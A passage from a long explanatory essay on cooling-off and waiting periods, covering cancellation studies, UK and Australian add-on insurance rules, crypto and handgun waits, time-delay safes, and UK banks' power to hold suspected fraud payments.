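Older studies also suggest that buyers rarely cancel. In 1969 the *Yale Law Journal* published a survey of dealers in Connecticut, where buyers had one day to cancel. Only seven dealers said customers had used the right, and only two of those had seen more than three cancellations. The FTC sponsored two more studies in 1981. One surveyed more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had bought something at home, at work or at a "product party" in the past year, and found nobody who had used the FTC's rule to cancel. In the other, 100 executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers canceled 0.3 percent of contracts within three days.

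In the 1981 consumer survey, only 28 buyers counted as dissatisfied, and seven of them had been unhappy before the goods arrived. If few people regret a purchase within three days, few will cancel it, even if the right works well.

A study from Deakin University in Australia comes closer to testing whether people cancel when they have a reason to. Paul Harrison and Josh Newton gave 759 people cooling-off and opt-in choices in an online survey. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. Around 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

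An online survey has no salesman in the living room and probably makes it easier to change one's mind than after a real sale, which makes the lack of cancellations more striking. But people may also put less effort into a decision that costs them nothing. Harrison's article omits the response rate, the size of each group, and what the 30 percent answered when the seller asked. The Consumer Action Law Centre, a consumer group, commissioned the study and used it to call for a change in the law. Harrison's earlier work on real home sales supports the main finding, though. In 2009 he found that buyers of an expensive and rather poor educational software package were very unlikely to cancel within ten days.

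### Why so few buyers cancel

Some buyers do not cancel because they are content with their purchase. The economist Fred McChesney argued in 1984 that the FTC's rule addressed a problem that hardly existed, and the 1981 survey gives this view some support. But contentment cannot explain the Deakin result, because those participants had an option they liked better and still did not take it.

Many buyers may not know that they can cancel. In Sovern's survey, 53 percent of the businesses that gave only written notice said that no customer ever canceled, compared with 27 percent of those that also mentioned the right aloud. In the first group, 20 percent reported a cancellation rate of 1 percent or more, compared with 43 percent in the second. One merchant explained not mentioning the right by saying that "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sovern did not assign businesses to the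 groups, so they may differ in other ways. But an experiment that Sovern describes also suggests that people overlook written notices. Many participants signed a consent form without even skimming it. The researchers then told them that the form was a fake, and that it had committed them to giving electric shocks and doing push-ups. A third still signed the real form without reading it.

The FTC's rule requires doorstep sellers to tell buyers aloud that they can cancel, but other American cooling-off laws require only written notice. Sovern recommends that those laws require spoken notice too. However, most businesses that did tell their customers reported cancellation rates below 1 percent, so better notice would not be enough to make cancellation common.

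A buyer who knows about the right may still be reluctant to use it. People value goods more once they own them, as the experiment with coffee mugs showed, and this effect may not depend on having the goods. In a study that Sovern cites, people who held a coupon for one option immediately liked that option more. People also defend choices they have made. Researchers found that participants rated a racehorse more highly after predicting that it would win. Embarrassment may also play a part. In the 1981 survey, some dissatisfied buyers said they had done nothing because they didn't want to offend the salesperson.

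Buyers also misjudge what they will do later. Someone who is unsure about a purchase may sign because it seems easy to cancel, and then never find the time to do it. This makes the right to cancel a useful selling point. Harrison told The New Daily that sellers are trained to use it this way, because a customer who has signed that night is less likely to back out. But when Sovern's assistants asked American businesses whether the right made people more willing to buy, 31 percent said yes and 58 percent said no.

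Sellers can also cite the right to cancel to defend a sale afterwards. When a customer sued the mortgage lender First Alliance over a loan, its founder told a newspaper that every borrower had two separate three-day periods to back out, and that this borrower had decided not to. If most people let such periods pass, a customer's failure to cancel is poor evidence that the sale was fair.

Finally, the period may end too early. About 82 percent of the buyers in the 1981 survey received their goods after the three days were over, so they could not check for defects before the period ended. The European period avoids this problem for goods because it starts on delivery. A longer period helps less when someone never read the notice or keeps putting off the decision.

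### Can an unused right restrain sellers?

The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it, because a delay can also discourage sellers from pressuring buyers, as Senator Frank Moss argued at the FTC's hearings in 1971. If every seller behaved better as a result, surveys would find very few cancellations because nobody would need to cancel.

Some early reports fit this account. The president of a Maryland consumer association told the FTC that it had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect in July 1970. Michigan's consumer council, however, received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, although the state already had a cooling-off law. The buyer had asked to cancel within three business days in only seven of those cases. In 2016 Anne Whitehouse, who represented Australian face-to-face sellers, told The New Daily that complaints about doorstep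 sales came to "0.0004 per cent, about four in 10,000". Those two numbers differ by a factor of 100, and all complaint figures leave out buyers who regretted a purchase but did not complain.

Sovern doubts that unscrupulous sellers would fear cancellations when they are so rare. In the 2010 survey, 65 percent of businesses said the right had cost them nothing, and another 18 percent said it had cost them very little. A rule that costs sellers nothing gives them little reason to change how they sell. But an honest contractor who never pressured anyone would also report no cost, so we can infer little from these answers about the sellers who refused to take part.

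A better test would compare similar buyers in places with and without the right. The 1981 consumer survey made this comparison for telephone sales, where only some American states had a cooling-off law. In those states, 76.6 percent of buyers were very satisfied with their purchases, compared with 69.6 percent elsewhere. But the samples were small, and people in states without a law were slightly more likely to think they had three days to cancel than people in states with one. This evidence does not establish that the right deters sellers, though it may deter those who care about returns and reputation.

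### Canceling or confirming

A right to cancel is an *opt-out* rule, because the contract stands unless the buyer acts. Under an *opt-in* rule, the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it, which in effect turns the cooling-off period into a waiting period. Harrison proposes that buyers who sign at home must contact the seller between 24 and 48 hours later to say they still want the goods. The seller could not contact them in the meantime.

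In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law under which buyers would owe nothing on a contract signed away from the seller's premises until they had affirmed it in writing. A witness at the FTC's hearings recommended this approach, but the FTC's rule instead gave buyers a right to cancel. Congress had made a similar choice in 1968. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms of home-secured credit three days before the deal. Negotiators from the two chambers changed this to a right to cancel within three days after the deal, and their report gave no reason for the change.

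Each rule makes a different mistake when people do nothing. Let *r* be the share of buyers who regret the purchase and *s* the share of people who fail to act, whatever they want. Under opt-out, the share of buyers stuck with something they regret is

*r* × *s*

Under opt-in, the share who lose a purchase they still wanted is

(1 − *r*) × *s*

Suppose that 100 people sign for the vacuum cleaner, 20 regret it, and half of each group fails to act. Opt-out leaves 10 people with a cleaner they do not want, while opt-in leaves 40 without one they did want. Opt-in produces four times as many mistakes, but each may cost much less. If the cleaner is worth only 600 to someone who regrets paying 900, each unwanted sale costs that buyer 300, or 3,000 in total. If a lapsed sale costs only the trouble of ordering again, say 20 per person, the total is 800.

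The comparison changes if the goods are urgent or the buyer loses a genuine discount. It also depends on people who want the goods being as likely to do nothing as people who regret them. Harrison instead expects customers who want a product badly enough to confirm, and sellers to have to offer better products to people who need them. He thinks an opt-in rule would do the most good for harmful products such as short-term loans and low-value insurance, where a lapsed sale may be no loss.

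Whitehouse, whose organization represents many of the big energy providers, objected that asking customers to agree again would put another barrier in their way, and that doorstep and telephone selling drives down prices. If a customer forgets to confirm a contract with a cheaper supplier, the contract lapses and the customer keeps paying the old supplier's higher price, perhaps for years. Inertia can therefore harm buyers under the opt-in rule much as it does under the opt-out rule.

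The design is harder still because 30 percent of the buyers in the Deakin study responded only when the seller asked them. Under Harrison's proposal nobody would ask, so their contracts would lapse, which would protect buyers who had been talked into the purchase but frustrate those who wanted it. Letting the seller call them would create another chance to apply pressure. A standard reminder from someone with no stake in the sale might reach these buyers without that risk, if it gave "confirm" and "cancel" equal prominence.

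## Waiting periods before a deal or handover can happen

Britain and Australia already use an opt-in rule for insurance that dealers and shops offer alongside another purchase. The seller has to get the customer's agreement after the first conversation. A customer who does nothing during the wait has no policy and no payment to recover.

A waiting period is also the only one of these delays that helps when the act is irreversible. An insurer can refund a premium, but a right to return a handgun within 14 days would not help someone its owner shot on the first day.

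### Insurance sold with a car

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers a shortfall in the motor insurer's payout when a car is stolen or written off. Suppose a driver pays £20,000 for a car and it is stolen two years later, when it is worth £13,000. The motor insurer pays £13,000, and a GAP policy can cover the other £7,000.

Most British buyers get this cover from the dealer who sells them the car. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a study of the market. *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) summarizes its main findings. Insurers paid out only £10 in claims for every £100 that dealers' customers spent on GAP premiums. Fifty-nine percent of those customers had not considered buying the insurance before the day they bought it, and many did not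 know that other firms sold it, often for less.

The FCA responded with a rule that took effect on 1 September 2015. The FCA's *Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) contracts* requires a dealer to give the customer written information, including the separate price of the policy, its main exclusions, the fact that other firms sell GAP cover, and when the sale can close. The dealer must then wait two clear days before selling the policy, so a customer who receives the information on Monday can normally buy on Thursday.

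The customer can bring this forward to Tuesday, but only if they contact the seller themselves, agree to the earlier date and confirm that they understand the usual restriction. Nobody can close the sale on Monday, so a salesman gains nothing by talking the customer into a waiver during the first conversation. The FCA's *Deferred opt-in for extended warranties* also sets a wait of two clear days for another common add-on. A customer who contacts the seller can shorten that wait only to one clear day, so the earliest date after a Monday is Wednesday.

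The two-day wait does car buyers little harm. According to the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *GAP insurance* (2026), owners can often take out a policy up to 90 days after buying the car. Some will lose a car during the wait, while they are uninsured. Before the rule began, the FCA estimated those losses at between £90,000 and £490,000. It also estimated that dealers' customers were overpaying for GAP insurance by at least £76 million a year.

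### The effect on GAP sales

Brauner and colleagues worked for the FCA, so they were assessing their own employer's rule. They collected sales records from 41 firms for the two years before and after the rule began. The prices below are adjusted for inflation.

| | Year before the rule | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold by dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
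| Policies sold separately | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |
| Average price from a dealer | £375 | £379 | £387 |
| Average price of a separate policy | £186 | £176 | £162 |

These figures suggest that the rule had a small effect that had almost gone by the second year, but they probably understate it, because more people were buying new cars on credit, which should have raised demand for GAP insurance. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, Brauner and colleagues compared GAP sales with sales of wheel protection, which pays for repairs to tires and alloy wheels. Dealers sell it in the same way, the rule did not cover it, and its sales had followed a similar trend to GAP sales before 2015. They assumed that the two trends would have stayed similar and attributed the later difference to the rule. This method, *difference in differences*, gave an estimated fall in dealers' GAP sales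 of 19 percent, with a range of 16 to 23 percent, which implies that dealers would have sold roughly 1.2 million policies a year without the rule.

That estimate assumes the rule did not affect sales of wheel protection, the comparison product. If dealers promoted wheel protection harder because they could no longer close a GAP sale on the day, the rule would have raised wheel protection sales, and the method would overstate the fall in GAP sales.

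The FCA had expected a fall of up to 32.5 percent, mostly because customers would switch to cheaper policies elsewhere, but few did. Even if every additional policy sold separately went to someone who would otherwise have bought from a dealer, switching would explain only 8 to 13 percent of the lost sales. Most of the missing customers apparently bought no GAP insurance. Some had decided against it, but others may have wanted the cover and never got around to going back, a mistake that an opt-in rule can be expected to cause. The evaluation puts the benefit to consumers at £26 million to £28 million a year, against continuing costs to firms of £1.4 million, but the benefit estimate depends partly on an assumption that a fifth of dealers' earlier sales were to people who did not need the policy.

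The sales records cannot separate the effect of the wait from that of the written information, because both requirements began on the same day. In a 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers, 78 percent of those who had bought GAP insurance from a dealer remembered the information, but 63 percent thought the sale had closed on the day the dealer first mentioned the product. Some dealers may have broken the rule, or buyers may have confused the day they decided with the day they signed, especially the 49 percent who had made up their minds before they bought the car. Still, 45 percent of dealers' customers said they had shopped around, up from 17 percent in a 2014 survey, though that survey recruited people differently.

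Dealers hardly changed their prices in response. This fits one of the cases in Michel and Stenzel's model, in which the seller keeps its price and sells to fewer people. It also helps explain why the rule did not solve the FCA's original problem. A two-day wait can keep some customers away from a bad policy, but those who come back get the same policy at much the same price. In December 2025 the FCA wrote that GAP insurance was still poor value, and that it had stepped in to stop new sales temporarily in 2024. It asked whether the waiting rule was worth keeping, and got mixed answers. The FCA's *Simplifying the insurance rules* (2026) left the rule alone while the regulator collects more data.

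### Australia's four days

Australia applied the idea far more widely. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into the country's financial industry, had found poor-value products and unfair selling across the add-on insurance market. Parliament passed a general waiting rule in December 2020, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2021) announced that the rule would apply from 5 October 2021.

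The Australian Treasury's *Deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2020) explains that nobody may sell add-on insurance, in person or online, until at least four clear days after the customer has committed to the main purchase. The law firm Ashurst's *ASIC publishes guidance on the deferred sales model for add-on insurance* says that a seller may advertise and discuss the insurance before the wait begins. The four days start only when the customer has both committed to the main purchase and received information in a form that ASIC prescribes. If someone orders a product on Monday and receives the information on Wednesday, the wait starts on Wednesday.

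A seller who withholds the information therefore delays its own sale. But under the American doorstep rule, the buyer's three days run out even if the seller never mentions them.

The Treasury's exemptions cover particular products and sellers, such as comprehensive car insurance and policies that a financial adviser recommends. ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021) also explains how firms can apply for individual exemptions. Under all of these exemptions, someone in authority must decide in advance that a type of sale doesn't need the wait, and a customer can't waive it at the counter.

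### A day's wait before buying crypto

Since 8 October 2023, firms that market cryptoassets such as Bitcoin in Britain have had to make first-time investors wait 24 hours. The FCA (2023) calls this a cooling-off period, although it comes before the investor can buy.

The rule applies to a "direct offer", a promotion that includes a way to invest, such as a payment button. The 24 hours begin when the consumer asks to see the offer, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Further UK crack down on crypto promotions*. The company making the offer may show it only if the consumer confirms the request at least a day later, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*. The company must also give risk warnings and check that the consumer has suitable knowledge and experience, and it may not pay bonuses for referring friends.

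The law firm White & Case's *New FCA rules for regulated firms marketing cryptoassets* notes that the wait applies only to people who are new to the firm. Even an experienced trader therefore has to wait again when joining a second firm. After waiting once, a beginner can make further investments with the same firm on impulse, even much larger ones.

The waiting period also relies on the firm to enforce it, even though the delay may drive customers away. Anyone who promotes crypto illegally in Britain faces up to two years in prison, which gives an ordinary business a strong reason to comply. A fraudster with a fake trading site is already breaking the law and can take the money at once. If a fraudster sends a victim to a genuine exchange, the victim would have to wait, but could still believe the fraudster's story afterwards and confirm the request.

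### Handguns

Some American states make people wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it, in the hope that anger or a suicidal impulse will pass first. The evidence on these laws is about deaths, rather than sales as it is for the insurance and crypto rules.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tracked every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Counting the District of Columbia as a state, 44 states had a waiting period at some point in those years. The researchers compared changes in deaths in states that adopted one with changes elsewhere over the same years. In simplified form, their model is

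ln(*r*) = state effect + year effect + *βW* + *γB* + other factors

Here *r* is the rate of gun homicide or suicide. *W* is 1 when a state has a waiting period and 0 otherwise, and *B* does the same for background checks on buyers. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Texas and Vermont, and the year effect accounts for anything that changed deaths equally everywhere. The other factors include poverty, income, age and alcohol consumption. After these adjustments, *β* is the effect of the waiting period. A *β* of about −0.19 means 17 percent fewer deaths.

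However, states choose their own laws, and a state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways too. The researchers therefore ran a second test using the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994 and required background checks, with a five-day wait to allow time for them. The act created new waiting periods in 19 states. Other states already had a waiting period, or had an instant-check system that made one unnecessary. Comparing the two groups helps to separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the check. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when a national instant-check system replaced it.

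| | All changes in state law, 1970–2014 | Brady Act, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | 17 percent lower | 17 percent lower |
| Fewer gun homicides a year in an average state | 36 | 39 |
| Gun suicides | 7 to 11 percent lower | 6 percent lower |
| Fewer gun suicides a year in an average state | 22 to 35 | 17 |

Luca and colleagues found no significant change in homicides by other means, so people who might have killed with a gun do not seem to have switched weapons. For suicide, some versions of the analysis suggested a partial shift to other methods. The homicide result held when the researchers allowed for each state's own long-term trend, but the suicide result did not.

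Other researchers have more confidence in the effect on suicide than in the effect on homicide. An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Ludwig and Cook in 2000, did not establish a fall in homicide. Luca and colleagues, who classified 16 states differently, attribute the difference in results to mistakes about which states already had waiting periods. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, which uses data up to 2021, still describes the evidence on homicide as limited, while accepting that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, a 2026 article on statistical methods, cites a literature review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer gun suicides. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, a systematic review, included two studies of waiting periods and raised serious concerns about the methods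 of both.

A 17 percent fall in gun homicides would be surprisingly large, because the wait does not affect anyone who already owns a gun. Policing and the drug trade also changed at different speeds in different states, and Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for all such changes. Their two tests agree, which makes some effect on homicide plausible, but the size of that effect is much less certain.

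If the handgun waiting-period laws do save lives, most of the effect would have to come from impulses fading or quarrels ending before the buyer gets the gun. The statistical model already accounts for background checks, and a handgun buyer need not learn anything new while waiting, whereas a GAP insurance customer receives a document that mentions cheaper sellers.

### Delays that nobody present can waive

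A time-delay safe applies the same principle over minutes rather than days. Some pharmacies use one to store opioids and other drugs that attract robbers. Entering the code starts a timer, and the safe stays locked until the timer runs out. The pharmacist has no code that opens it sooner, so a robber cannot get one by making threats.

Suppose a robber values the drugs at $5,000 and would regard an arrest as a loss of $50,000. If every minute in the shop brings a 2 percent chance of arrest, the chance of arrest over *t* minutes is

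1 − 0.98ᵗ

For a two-minute robbery, that comes to about 4 percent, or an expected loss of $2,000, and the robbery looks worthwhile. Over 15 minutes, the chance rises to 26 percent and the expected loss to $13,000. The timer deters only robbers who know about it beforehand, so a pharmacy with such a safe needs a clear sign at the door. A robber who learns of it only at the counter may stay and become more dangerous.

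A drop in robberies after pharmacies install these safes does not prove that they work. Pharmacies are most likely to buy them after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. The police may have caught a gang responsible for many of the robberies, or robbers may have moved on to pharmacies with ordinary safes. A convincing comparison would include similar pharmacies that had not yet installed one and count robberies across the whole area.

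The argument for giving staff no override does not depend on those figures. A waiver that the person under pressure can use gives the other side a reason to threaten or deceive them. A robber can force a pharmacist to use an override, and a caller posing as a bank's fraud team can persuade a frightened customer to use one willingly. Threatening or deceiving the people present is pointless when none of them can shorten the wait.

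Waiting periods also delay people in real emergencies. A patient in severe pain may need a drug locked in a time-delay safe, and someone whose violent former partner has just made a threat may want a handgun that day for protection. A pharmacy can reduce the problem by keeping a small supply outside the safe, but this leaves robbers something to take. A compromise is harder to find for handguns, because the dealer cannot easily tell a frightened buyer from an angry one who claims to be frightened.

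The GAP rule compromises by allowing a waiver only on a later day and only if the customer makes the approach. This works well against pressure that stops when the customer leaves the showroom, but it would be weak against a fraudster who phones again the next morning and tells the victim what to ask for. In that case, it is safer to give the power to end a delay early to someone elsewhere who has not heard from the fraudster and can check the story independently, as a bank's staff may do when they hold a payment.

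## How UK banks may hold a suspicious payment

HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* came into force on 30 October 2024 and gave British banks a legal power to hold suspicious payments. If a bank suspects that someone has deceived its customer into making a transfer, it may hold the money until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must use that time to contact the customer, or someone else who may know more, and decide whether to make the payment.

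Ordinarily, the customer's bank has only until the end of the next business day to get the money to the recipient's bank, under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017). Before the 2024 amendment, a bank with doubts had to pay or refuse by then, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Treasury thought this deadline too short for complicated investment and romance scams, in which bank staff have to "break the spell" of the fraudster. Staff also have to spot the problem before the money goes, and 98 percent of APP fraud in 2023 went through Faster Payments, the British system that moves money almost instantly.

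A customer who ignored the bank's warnings could usually insist on paying. The barristers Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, describe a 2023 case against Barclays in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a bank is liable for APP fraud if it makes the transfer despite signs of fraud. The victim gives the order personally, so it is valid, and a bank must generally carry out a valid order.

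### When a bank may hold a payment

To hold a payment for longer, a bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must do so by the end of the business day after it receives the order.

The meaning of "reasonable grounds" comes from the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024, FG24/6). The bank's suspicion must rest on objective facts rather than speculation, but it need not amount to knowledge. Evans and Patel compare this with the test police officers must meet before they stop and search someone. On their reading, a bank can have reasonable grounds even when the evidence as a whole is not persuasive.

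A payment does not meet the test merely because it is unusual. The FCA points out that customers with steady habits sometimes make out-of-character payments, and that many others have erratic accounts for good reasons. For example, a customer who has never sent more than £500 might order a £12,000 transfer to a new recipient to buy a car, so the amount is only a reason to look further. If the bank then learns that the recipient's account opened last week and has already forwarded several incoming payments abroad, it has facts on which to base a suspicion.

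Before the guidance appeared, Evans and Patel were unsure whether banks could rely on signs like these. The FCA's guidance suggests that they can, because it tells banks to consider the circumstances of the individual payment, their own intelligence and the results of their fraud-detection technology. The draft also listed particular risk factors, but the FCA removed the list. Many firms had objected that fraudsters would soon change their methods, and that a list would push banks into delaying any payment that matched an item on it. Others had wanted to keep the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments.

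A bank also cannot hold a whole category of payments just because some of them are fraudulent. HM Treasury requires it to have grounds for each payment it holds. Evans and Patel give the example of cryptocurrency purchases, of which perhaps 1 percent follow a fraud. A bank that held them all would delay 99 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one.

The regulations require only that the payment order came "subsequent to" fraud or dishonesty, which Evans and Patel consider a looser link than causation. They ask whether a bank could block payments to a timeshare broker because of online reports that the broker recklessly misdescribes its properties. They also warn that a bank that uses an AI system to assess payments may later have to explain how the system reached its result.

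### What the bank must do during the hold

The bank may hold the payment only to find out whether to make it. It can ask the customer, the police, the recipient's bank or a firm that passed on the customer's order. Once it decides that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money. The FCA specifically rejects a policy of waiting until the end of the fourth day. A bank therefore cannot use a hold as a cooling-off period, solely to give the customer time to reconsider.

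The bank can, however, use the conversation to try to talk the customer out of paying. Firms asked the FCA to make this clear because a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. The FCA confirmed that the time limits do not stop a bank from also discouraging the customer from paying through another bank.

The recipient's bank often has the most useful information, such as the account's age and past transactions. But firms told the FCA that they had no shared system or legal framework for exchanging details of a delayed payment at the time the customer submits it. The FCA changed its draft from telling banks that they "should" share information to encouraging them to do so, within data-protection law. The sending bank may therefore get no reply when it asks the recipient's bank for information.

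By the end of the business day after it received the order, the bank must tell the customer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them. The FCA expects this notice to include the grounds for suspicion, so that the customer can understand the risk. A specific fact about the recipient's account gives even a well-coached victim like Lily something to check. The FCA also says that banks will probably need a phone line or branch staff to answer questions, and that the bank should tell the customer what it decides.

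A bank does not have to notify the customer if doing so would be unlawful, for example because it might alert a suspect to an investigation. Evans and Patel worry that some customers will as a result receive only a vague reference to fraud, which would not help them judge the payment and might make them suspect the recipient unfairly.

The money stays in the customer's account during the hold and continues to earn any interest, but the customer cannot spend it. The bank must cover any charges or interest the delay causes, even if it eventually refuses the payment. For example, a customer whose credit-card payment arrives late can recover the late fee and the extra interest, but this rule does not cover profit lost because share prices rose during the hold.

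That limit may not protect a bank that holds a payment without reasonable grounds. Evans and Patel argue that such a bank would break its agreement with the customer and might owe more than interest and charges. Even when a hold is lawful, the bank seems to remain liable for charges that build up while the customer ignores its messages.

### Two timelines

The dates in the table apply if the bank's business days run from Monday to Friday, each ends at midnight, and there are no public holidays.

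| | Order received on Monday | Order received on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for an ordinary payment | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
| Deadline for establishing grounds and telling the customer | End of Tuesday | End of Friday |
| Latest end of a hold | End of Friday | End of the following Wednesday |
| Extra time beyond the ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest wait after an order at noon | 108 hours | 156 hours |

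HM Treasury describes the power as a delay of up to "a further 72 hours". That is correct for the Monday order if the count starts from the ordinary deadline at the end of Tuesday, but wrong for the Thursday order, because the weekend adds two days. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) leaves out the word "further" and describes a delay of up to 72 hours, so this sounds like the whole wait. A customer used to instant transfers will count from when they press "send", and on that count even the Monday hold can last four and a half days.

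Public holidays extend the hold further. Evans and Patel put the longest hold at eight calendar days, which matches an order received in England on the Thursday before Easter. But a bank that receives an order on Thursday 24 December 2026 could hold it until the end of Monday 4 January, 11 days later.

These are maximums, and a single phone call may settle the matter in minutes. The earlier deadline can be harder for the bank to meet. If its staff become suspicious late on Tuesday afternoon about a payment ordered on Monday, they have until the end of Tuesday to establish their grounds and notify the customer.

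### When the time runs out

The bank must make or refuse the payment by the end of the fourth business day, unless the customer has withdrawn the order. To refuse, it must still meet the usual legal conditions, though the FCA gives it until the end of the hold to do so.

The hardest case is when a customer never answers. Firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing more. It replied only that the conditions for refusing had not changed. Evans and Patel write that a customer who ignores a clear warning might have to accept the loss, but that the silence could also be another sign of fraud. They advise banks to follow up through different channels, since a fraudster who has told the victim to ignore text messages may not have prepared them for a phone call.

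A customer cannot end the hold just by saying the payment is urgent. Consumers, charities and microenterprises (very small businesses) cannot opt out of the rules in advance. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that some or all of the rules will not apply. Evans and Patel suggest that such a business might accept holds only above a certain amount, so that routine payments to suppliers go through on time. They also suspect that some banks will write a complete opt-out into their standard terms to avoid disputes over delayed payments.

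### Payments outside the power

The power applies only to sterling payments that the payer initiates between UK accounts. A bank therefore cannot use it to hold a transfer abroad or a card payment, which the recipient initiates. HM Treasury also excludes paper payment orders.

It does cover payments that a customer makes through an *open banking* service, which passes the order to the customer's bank. If the bank delays a payment for a sofa, the shopper may think the sofa is paid for while the shop, seeing no money, assumes the order has fallen through. The payment may then arrive days later. Firms asked the FCA to make banks tell the open banking service about a delay. The FCA did not do so, but it told banks to treat these payments like any others unless they have objective, documented reasons not to.

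A bank also cannot use the power when it suspects its own customer of the fraud. If a thief receives £8,000 from a victim and orders the bank to send it on to another account, the thief is now the payer, so the bank has to follow money laundering law instead. It can ask the National Crime Agency for a legal defense before dealing with money that it suspects is criminal. If a bank first thinks its customer is a victim but later suspects the customer of involvement, the FCA says the bank should not share its concerns with the customer.

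Separate rules apply to incoming money. The recipient's bank must normally make it available at once, with no equivalent four-day period for checks. But the FCA considers that a bank is not liable for a delay if releasing the money would break the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if, for reasons outside the bank's control, the officer responsible cannot yet tell whether it would. The officer might need information from the sender's bank or the police, for instance. The bank must act as quickly as practicable and release the money once it concludes that it lawfully can.

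This delay has no fixed limit in days, and it could in principle follow a hold by the sender's bank. One respondent asked the FCA for clearer rules on the combined wait, but others did not expect both delays to affect the same payment. The FCA left the guidance unchanged.

### Why banks have a reason to use it

The regulations say that a bank "may" delay a payment. HM Treasury stresses that banks are not obliged to, and expects them to do so only when they gain from it. Most of that gain comes from the reimbursement requirement, which took effect on 7 October 2024, about three weeks before the power to delay payments did.

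The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024) (FPS APP scam reimbursement requirement)* (2024) requires the sending bank to reimburse a victim who reports a payment the rule covers. Fitzgerald and Simpson (2023), of the regulator's staff, explained in *Fighting APP Fraud* that the sending and receiving banks would split the cost equally. The sending bank normally has five business days to pay. It can pause that deadline while it gathers information, but the law firm Freshfields (2024) notes that it must close the claim within 35 business days.

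The rule protects individuals, microenterprises and charities that send money to an account in the UK. They must claim within 13 months of the last payment in the scam. The rule covers Faster Payments, and Financial Institutions News' *PSR confirms CHAPS APP reimbursement direction* describes a parallel rule for CHAPS, which people often use to buy houses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement policy* sets a maximum of £85,000 for each Faster Payments claim. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, though not from a vulnerable customer's claim. A victim who loses £10,000 can therefore expect at least £9,900 back. If the loss is £100,000, the victim may have to bear £15,000 or slightly more.

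Banks do not have to reimburse customers who took part in the fraud. They can also reject a claim if the customer was grossly negligent in failing to meet the *consumer standard of caution*. Frontier Economics (2026) defines this as heeding relevant warnings, reporting a suspected scam promptly, answering requests for information and agreeing to a police report where required. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Requirement 1* (2024), a bank cannot reject a claim for gross negligence if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

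A simple calculation shows when a hold makes financial sense for the sending bank. Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *q* the chance that a hold would stop the fraud, and *L* the amount. If the loss is below the maximum and we ignore the excess, the bank's expected saving is half the loss that the hold prevents:

*p* × *q* × *L* / 2

Suppose *p* is 20 percent, *q* is 50 percent, and each hold costs the bank £50 in staff time and charges. For a transfer of £10,000, the expected saving is £500, so the hold is worthwhile. For £660, the average loss in a purchase scam in 2024, the expected saving is £33. On these assumptions, a hold saves the bank more than it costs only when the transfer is above £1,000. Banks therefore have little financial reason to interrupt a typical purchase scam, even where a short delay would stop it.

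The calculation also leaves out costs that fall on other people. The bank does not compensate the customer for a lost opportunity or the recipient for a lost sale, so it may hold too many large payments. But it also bears only half of a reimbursed loss and nothing above the maximum, so it may hold too few. The FCA tries to limit unnecessary holds by telling banks to record the grounds, length and outcome of each hold. It also cites their general duty to avoid foreseeable harm to customers without putting unreasonable barriers in their way.

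A hold may help the bank even if the customer pays anyway. Evans and Patel note that a bank may be able to reject a later claim if it clearly told the customer how likely fraud was and the customer went ahead. A notice that only gives the reason for the delay may not be specific enough. But Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that banks rejected only about 2 percent of claims for lack of caution in the first quarter of 2026. Preventing the payment is therefore a much more reliable way to avoid reimbursing the customer than giving a warning and letting the payment through.

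The incentive is weaker for larger businesses, because the reimbursement requirement does not protect them. Evans and Patel think such a business might instead sue a bank that failed to use its power, arguing that the power carries an implied duty to act reasonably. The claim would be strongest if the bank had received a detailed and credible police report about an account and kept sending money to it. The bank could reply that the customer would have paid even after a delay. As of 2024, no court had tested the argument. Consumers like Lily can still complain to the ombudsman about a bank that never uses the power.

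### Proposed changes

The rules on holding payments had not changed by 9 August 2026, when *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* were last officially checked. The FCA has moved its guidance into its general handbook on payment services, according to *FCA*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

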